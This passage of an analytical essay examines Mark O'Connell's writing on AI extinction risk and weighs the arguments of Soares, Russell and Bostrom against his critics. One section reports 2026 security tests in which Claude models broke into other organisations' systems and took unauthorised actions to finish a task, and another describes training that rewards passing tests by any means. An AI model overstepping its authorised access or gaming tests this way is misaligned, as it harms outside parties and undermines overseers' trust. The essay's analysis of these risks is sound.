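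O'Connell told Vice that people who worry about existential risk expect disaster from wrong instructions, not from "Terminator level malice". He said computers are incredibly intelligent but also "incredibly stupid". Critics doubt that one machine could be both. They argue that a machine would need to understand people very well to kill every animal on Earth while people tried to stop it. Such a machine would surely also understand that someone who asks for an end to cancer wants the patients to live.

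Bostrom answers that understanding a wish doesn't make a machine care about it. He draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. A tax lawyer may know what a legislature intended and still look for the loophole. In the same way, the cancer machine could know what the doctors meant and use that knowledge only to predict when they would try to stop it. Bostrom adds that his view holds even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire could outweigh whatever the machine came to believe about morality. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) says that he answers critics in a similar way in *Superintelligence*, by supposing that an AI could have final goals stable and strong enough to override everything else.

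This defeats the claim that a clever machine is bound to do what people mean. It works less well against the more modest reply that engineers could use the machine's understanding. If a machine can work out what people want, its makers can try to give it the goal of doing what people want, which is close to what Russell proposes. The dispute is then about whether anyone knows how to give a machine a goal at all.

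### Goals that nobody wrote down

In the cancer story, somebody gives the wrong order. Soares now argues that nobody can choose what goals a trained AI will have, so the danger doesn't depend on a wrong order. During training, a program adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the AI's answers score well, but the developers may not know why they do. If an AI earns a reward whenever its code passes a test, its goal may become writing good code, or passing tests by any available means. The two goals produce the same results until a test is flawed. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares and Mounk discussed why AI is harder to control than traditional software and what happens when machines develop motivations.

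Soares now worries about something much closer to machines forming their own goals at humanity's expense, which Russell had insisted to O'Connell was not the problem. Soares thinks even a perfectly clear instruction gives limited protection, since the AI may follow it for reasons unrelated to what its makers value. Russell's remedy has the same problem, because engineers would have to train a machine to be uncertain about human wishes and then find out whether the training had worked.

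The change also weakens the objection about understanding. A current AI model asked to end cancer would interpret the request to mean that the patients should survive, so the literal-minded machine in O'Connell's chapter does not describe today's systems well. Soares can accept this and keep his argument, because he questions the models' goals, not their understanding. Someone who knows the argument only from the cancer story could reasonably reject it without encountering the version Soares now defends.

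### When models went too far

Bostrom's theses can't settle what training produces. Some of the evidence from 2026 comes from security tests that went wrong. An outside company built exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked computer systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the models connected to the internet, and in four cases a model broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic was running the models without the safeguards against hacking that its released products have, which is normal in such tests.

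According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That search missed some records, and a fourth case, from January 2026, turned up in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Most of the 481 million records came from work in which a break-in of this kind could hardly have happened, so four in 481 million is a misleadingly low rate. Anthropic also relied on Claude to review its own behavior, which is a little awkward.

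People dispute how much this reveals about the models' goals, since a model that believes it is in a simulation has some excuse for attacking what it finds there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the critic Nathan Calvin complained about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already blamed poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

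The second explanation is more convincing, because the set-up mistake can't explain a similar case in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model called Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Its safeguards were also off. These models sacrificed something the task left out in order to finish it, as Russell's argument predicts. The cases give much less support to Omohundro's argument, since breaking into a computer to complete an exercise is different from seeking power or survival. None of these actions came close to killing anyone.

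For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about. The report also admitted that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

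Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because of what the models could not yet do. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

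That verdict partly supports both Soares and his critics. It contradicts any suggestion that current models are about to kill everyone, though Soares made no such claim in 2015. But if the models are safe mainly because they are too weak to do great harm, the risk has to be reassessed with each stronger model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. It also said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

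## O'Connell's reading of the fear as religion and self-importance

Soares and Russell explained their fear by talking about machines, but O'Connell explains it by talking about the people who are afraid. Near the end of the Slate adaptation, he writes that at times the whole idea of existential risk seemed to him "a narcissistic fantasy of heroism and control" on the part of "computer programmers and tech entrepreneurs and other cloistered egomaniacal geeks" who think the fate of the species lies in their hands.

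He explained his reasoning more fully to Gaffney in June 2017. He said that people who talk about superintelligence expect either to merge with it in something like the Rapture or to die because of it. "It's either heaven or hell, you know?" he said. In his account, both views assume that technology determines the outcome, so only programmers can save the world. O'Connell had heard similar claims from Silicon Valley, where people promise that each new app will change everything, and he thought the fear of extinction was the same boast on a larger scale.

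Religion and self-importance are separate charges. Many religious people expect the world to end and don't think they can do anything about it, and an engineer can overrate his work without being religious.

O'Connell's account of Soares gives some support to the charge of religion. Soares believed that if people avoided annihilation, a wonderful future would inevitably follow, which leaves only damnation or salvation. But the faithful escape in the Rapture, whereas Soares expected to die with everybody else and was trying to prevent the event he predicted. He is closer to Jonah, who warns Nineveh that it will be overthrown and then sees the city spared because its people listened.

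O'Connell told Gaffney that he had no serious religious upbringing, only a nominal Catholic baptism. But he told The Millions that spending time with Catholic priests for another project while he wrote the book made him see the connections between transhumanism and religion. Transhumanists mostly dislike the comparison. O'Connell went to a conference on transhumanism and religion that hardly anyone attended, and heard that the movement considered the subject taboo. Those who admit the resemblance say technology can deliver what religion only promised.

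### A monk in odd socks

The adaptation makes Soares look like a holy man before he has said much. O'Connell's first sentence about him mentions his "monkish skull". He has a close-shaven head and "an air of tightly controlled calm". He wears no shoes and mismatched socks, one plain blue and the other white with a pattern of cogs and wheels. His office contains chairs, a whiteboard, and a desk with a laptop and a single book on it. The room resembles a monk's cell, so the word "cloistered" seems to fit when O'Connell later applies it to people like Soares.

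Almost all the religious language is O'Connell's. He writes of "digital grace", a machine's "mysterious ways" and an "alpha and omega of zeroes and ones". In the words he quotes from Soares, only "doom" has any religious history, and the rest is about meat, chimps and person-years. O'Connell also gives an ordinary explanation for the bare room, that Soares had only just taken over the job.

O'Connell doesn't describe Russell this way. He introduces Russell through his textbook and doesn't mention his face, his clothes or, apart from a computer screen, his furniture. Russell also took the danger seriously, but he would be harder to portray as a monk.

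O'Connell does this elsewhere in the book. The Stinging Fly, in an admiring review, quotes his description of Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to end ageing, as resembling "a medieval saint: the fanatical thinness, the holy fury in the eyes". The description is vivid and tells readers how de Grey struck O'Connell, but de Grey's appearance has no bearing on whether he is right about biology.

### What "default path" means

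Soares told O'Connell that "without people like us pushing this agenda, the default path is surely doom". O'Connell had never heard the phrase "default path", and it stayed with him. He assumed it was a programming term, and later learned that it referred to the list of directories in which an operating system looks for programs to run. He decided that the phrase contained "an entire view of reality", in which the world is "an arcane system of commands and actions" and strict logic will either destroy or save it. He writes that this was exactly the apocalypse "that a computer programmer would imagine".

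O'Connell's definition is accurate for the word "path". When someone types the name of a program, many operating systems search a list of folders called the path. The default path is the list the system uses if nobody has set another one. O'Connell leaves out that condition, which is the only part that matters to what Soares said.

Soares was almost certainly using "default" in its ordinary sense of what happens if nobody intervenes, which was common among people who worked on the problem. The word means much the same outside computing, as when a defendant who fails to turn up in court loses by default. Soares explained his meaning with the words "without people like us pushing this agenda". The book on his desk, Bostrom's "Superintelligence", has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", where "default" describes an outcome, not a list of folders.

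The sentence is also a poor example of the world view that O'Connell finds in it. Soares had just said he hoped more publicity would make AI researchers worry, so he was talking about persuading people, who don't run like programs. The first remark O'Connell quotes from Soares is a much better example, because it does apply a programmer's word to a person: for now, you can only "run a human being" on meat.

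The charge of self-importance is stronger. Soares says that everyone will die without "people like us", and he calls the problem that he left Google to work on "the most important thing in the world, by some distance". O'Connell's word "grandiose" is fair if Soares was wrong about AI, but if he was right, and fewer than ten people were working on the problem, he was describing his job accurately.

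### Paperclips and capitalism

O'Connell told Gaffney that he was "fairly staunchly anti-capitalist". In the adaptation, this shows mainly in his joke that Musk, Thiel and Gates, whom he calls capitalism's "great philosopher kings", are frightened of its "most cherished ideal". He doesn't say there that the machine that turns the planet into paperclips represents capitalism.

In an interview with The Millions, the interviewer raised the link to capitalism, calling the paperclip example a "nightmarish vision of productivity". O'Connell replied that people who value themselves by how much information they can process will always lose to machines in the end, and that this was part of what disturbed him about the logic of capitalism. He said the idea was in the background of the book. He also expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers, because capital always tries to replace labour with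 machinery.

The comparison is a good one, because a company that pursues profit and ignores whatever its accounts leave out behaves rather like a machine with a misspecified objective. A commenter on Scott Aaronson's *Book Review: 'The AI Does Not Hate You' by Tom Chivers* (2019) gave an example that involves both a company and a machine. According to the commenter, YouTube tuned its recommendation system to increase viewing time, and the system began to push conspiracy videos because the few people who like them watch so many. The commenter thought the story about AI risk worked extremely well as a metaphor for this but would never literally come true.

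But a good metaphor can also be an accurate forecast. If companies already harm people by chasing narrow targets, they may well rush to build powerful machines that do the same. Anti-capitalists therefore have more reason than most people to take Soares seriously.

### "Terrifyingly right"

At other times O'Connell was convinced that he was the deluded one and that Soares was "absolutely, terrifyingly right". He found it "if not quite plausible, on some level intuitively, poetically, mythologically right" that some of the cleverest people in the world were spending their days on something that would destroy everybody, since building ingenious devices and destroying things was what humans did.

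O'Connell is suspicious of Soares's story in one paragraph and persuaded by it in the next, both largely because it resembles a myth. He doesn't say in either paragraph which step of Soares's argument he accepts or rejects. He had an argument available, since he told Gaffney that humans have wiped out many species as their technology improved, and that a machine might treat us the way we have treated other primates. That is at least a reason to worry about being the less intelligent party.

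In The Millions, O'Connell said that nothing he heard from transhumanists was completely illogical, "and yet the end result was always completely insane". He admitted that he didn't have the skills to pick their arguments apart. It can be sensible to reject a long argument without finding the mistake in it, because if the conclusion is absurd enough, one of the steps is probably wrong. But this depends on having a reliable sense of what is absurd, and in 2015 nobody had much experience of powerful AI to base one on. O'Connell later conceded something close to this in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025), writing that in 2014 and 2015 there had been "no real sense" that the technology would come to define the world so quickly.

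### Motives and evidence

A belief can flatter the person who holds it and still be true. Discovering an epidemic makes a doctor important, for example, but the epidemic is still real. So even if O'Connell is right about why programmers fear AI, he hasn't shown that their fear is mistaken.

O'Connell couldn't check Soares's reasoning and had to decide whether to trust him, so it was fair to ask what Soares got out of his beliefs. Soares ran an institute that depended on donors, but he had also given up a lucrative job, and he was predicting his own death. People who say AI is safe need the same scrutiny, and many of them stand to make far more money than he did.

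O'Connell has applied the idea to himself. In Next Big Idea Club's *Would You Become a Computer If It Meant You Could Live Forever?*, he said that everyone's vision of the apocalypse is "completely tied to our ideology". Right-wing survivalists fear a nuclear attack, or an epidemic that sends people out of the cities to rob them. He expects capitalism to destroy us through climate change, which he cheerfully called "a left-wing apocalypse" that suited all his other views. He didn't conclude that he was wrong about the climate, and he had no reason to, because the evidence for warming doesn't depend on his politics. Soares's fear should also be judged on the evidence, though he had far less of it in 2015.

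### What the reviewers wanted

Several reviewers thought O'Connell had missed something, but disagreed about what. Max Read wanted more about money. In VICE, he called the AI apocalypse "hypothetical and unlikely" and joked that Soares's job seemed to be giving apocalyptic quotes to reporters. Read gave no reason for calling it unlikely. John Gray complained that O'Connell offers feelings where he needs reasons, and that complaint applies to Read as well.

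In *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious* (2017), the historian Patrick McCray pointed out that technology companies and their executives partly fund the institutes that study existential risk. He wrote that a cynic might call the whole enterprise a "self-licking ice cream cone", an organisation that exists to keep itself going. He thought executives should worry less about future AI than about the "natural stupidity" already damaging society. The funding is a good reason to ask what the institutes leave out. But it is harder to see why a company would pay people to say that its product may kill everyone, whereas tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

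Nicole Clark and Piero Scaruffi disagreed about O'Connell's comparison of transhumanism to religion. Clark, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, objected to his heavy-handedness. She thought the comparison showed little beyond a shared promise of immortality, and suspected him of using it to show off his reading. She thought a better parallel was that both put faith in something unproven. She also thought he caricatured his subjects, whereas a reviewer in The Stinging Fly thought his empathy saved the book from becoming a parade of eccentrics. Scaruffi (2022), in *Mark O'Connell*, said that he stresses the religious side of transhumanism even more than O'Connell does, because humans start new religions all the time and transhumanism is one of them.

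Scaruffi's other complaint is more useful. He noticed that O'Connell had not interviewed the sceptics, of whom Scaruffi is one, and guessed that including them would have made the book harder to sell. In the Slate adaptation, nobody who knows about AI argues against Soares or Russell, so O'Connell has to supply all the doubt himself. He can't dispute their reasoning, so he relies on details of appearance such as shaved heads and socks. Interviewing a critic such as Oren Etzioni would have given him better grounds for doubt.

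Two later books show what O'Connell might have done. Tom Chivers, a British journalist who had studied philosophy, interviewed many of the people around Yudkowsky for "The AI Does Not Hate You" (2019). Like O'Connell, he wondered whether he should worry about his children. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised Chivers for asking whether the ideas were true, when other outsiders had mostly asked how odd or offensive they were, and for making sure he could state an argument correctly before attacking it. Aaronson had reason to like the book, because it defends him and he had grown close to the community, but he still didn't know whether the risk was worth worrying about.

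Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, is much more hostile in "More Everything Forever" (2025). Like O'Connell, he treats Silicon Valley's vision of the future as a promise of salvation that suits the people who make it. But he also argues that much of that vision, including superintelligence, is scientifically implausible, which is an argument that readers who disagree with him can check.

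### After the book

It has become harder to describe the people who worry about extinction as cloistered. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on neural networks. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024. According to Haggstrom's *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Hinton shocked the guests at the banquet by warning that the technology he was there to celebrate could lead to catastrophe.

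Hinton hardly needed the attention, and he was casting doubt on his own life's work, though a man who says that his invention might end the world is certainly claiming that it matters. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, has dismissed the fear for years. Neither vanity nor expertise explains why they disagree. The "global priority" proposed in the statement would also involve governments at least as much as programmers.

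O'Connell (2024), in *The machine does it coldly*, quoted the statement and named two of its signatories, Bill Gates and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but they didn't change his mind. He called the "Terminator-esque scenario" of extinction "palpably absurd". This description is odd because he had earlier told Vice that the people worried about AI did not expect Terminator-style malice.

His main complaint in that column was that the "doomers" ignored what AI was already doing. The Israeli magazine +972 had reported that the army used a system called Lavender to mark some 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets, and that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each. The army denied much of this and said Lavender was only a database. O'Connell's anger is easy to understand, but deaths in one war are not evidence about whether a later machine could kill everyone. He was also wrong to say that the doomers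 were interested only in abstractions. Russell had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and in 2017 he made "Slaughterbots", a short film about killer drones, with the Future of Life Institute.

O'Connell remained frank about how little he understood the technology, writing in a column for The Irish Times (2025) that January that he would be "at a total loss" to explain how ChatGPT answers a prompt. Two months later, in The Irish Times' *AI is already a focus of endless delusion, magical thinking* (2025), he compared predictions of human-level AI to myth and called programs like ChatGPT "a kind of luxury search engine" that tends to make things up. That description has aged badly, because Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during the security tests, which search engines do not do. He was sharper about money in the same column, writing that talk of human-level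 AI raises the value of the companies that say they are close to building it, but that it was "pretty clear" to him that their leaders believed what they were saying.

By 2026 O'Connell's attention had moved from the programmers' vanity to the industry's finances, as Read had wanted. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and newspapers again ran many stories about extinction. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders issue such warnings, they mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. O'Connell's column, *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), appeared three days later. According to the newspaper's summary, it says that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's demand for capital.

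Coxon had already rejected the sales-pitch theory, saying of his former colleagues' fears, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted by MacInnes in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*). His resignation is decent evidence that the fear is sincere, though investors can make money from it even if it is. The theory is most convincing about executives who warn of extinction while raising money to build what they are warning about. It doesn't work for Soares, who has nothing to sell investors and wants governments to shut the industry down.
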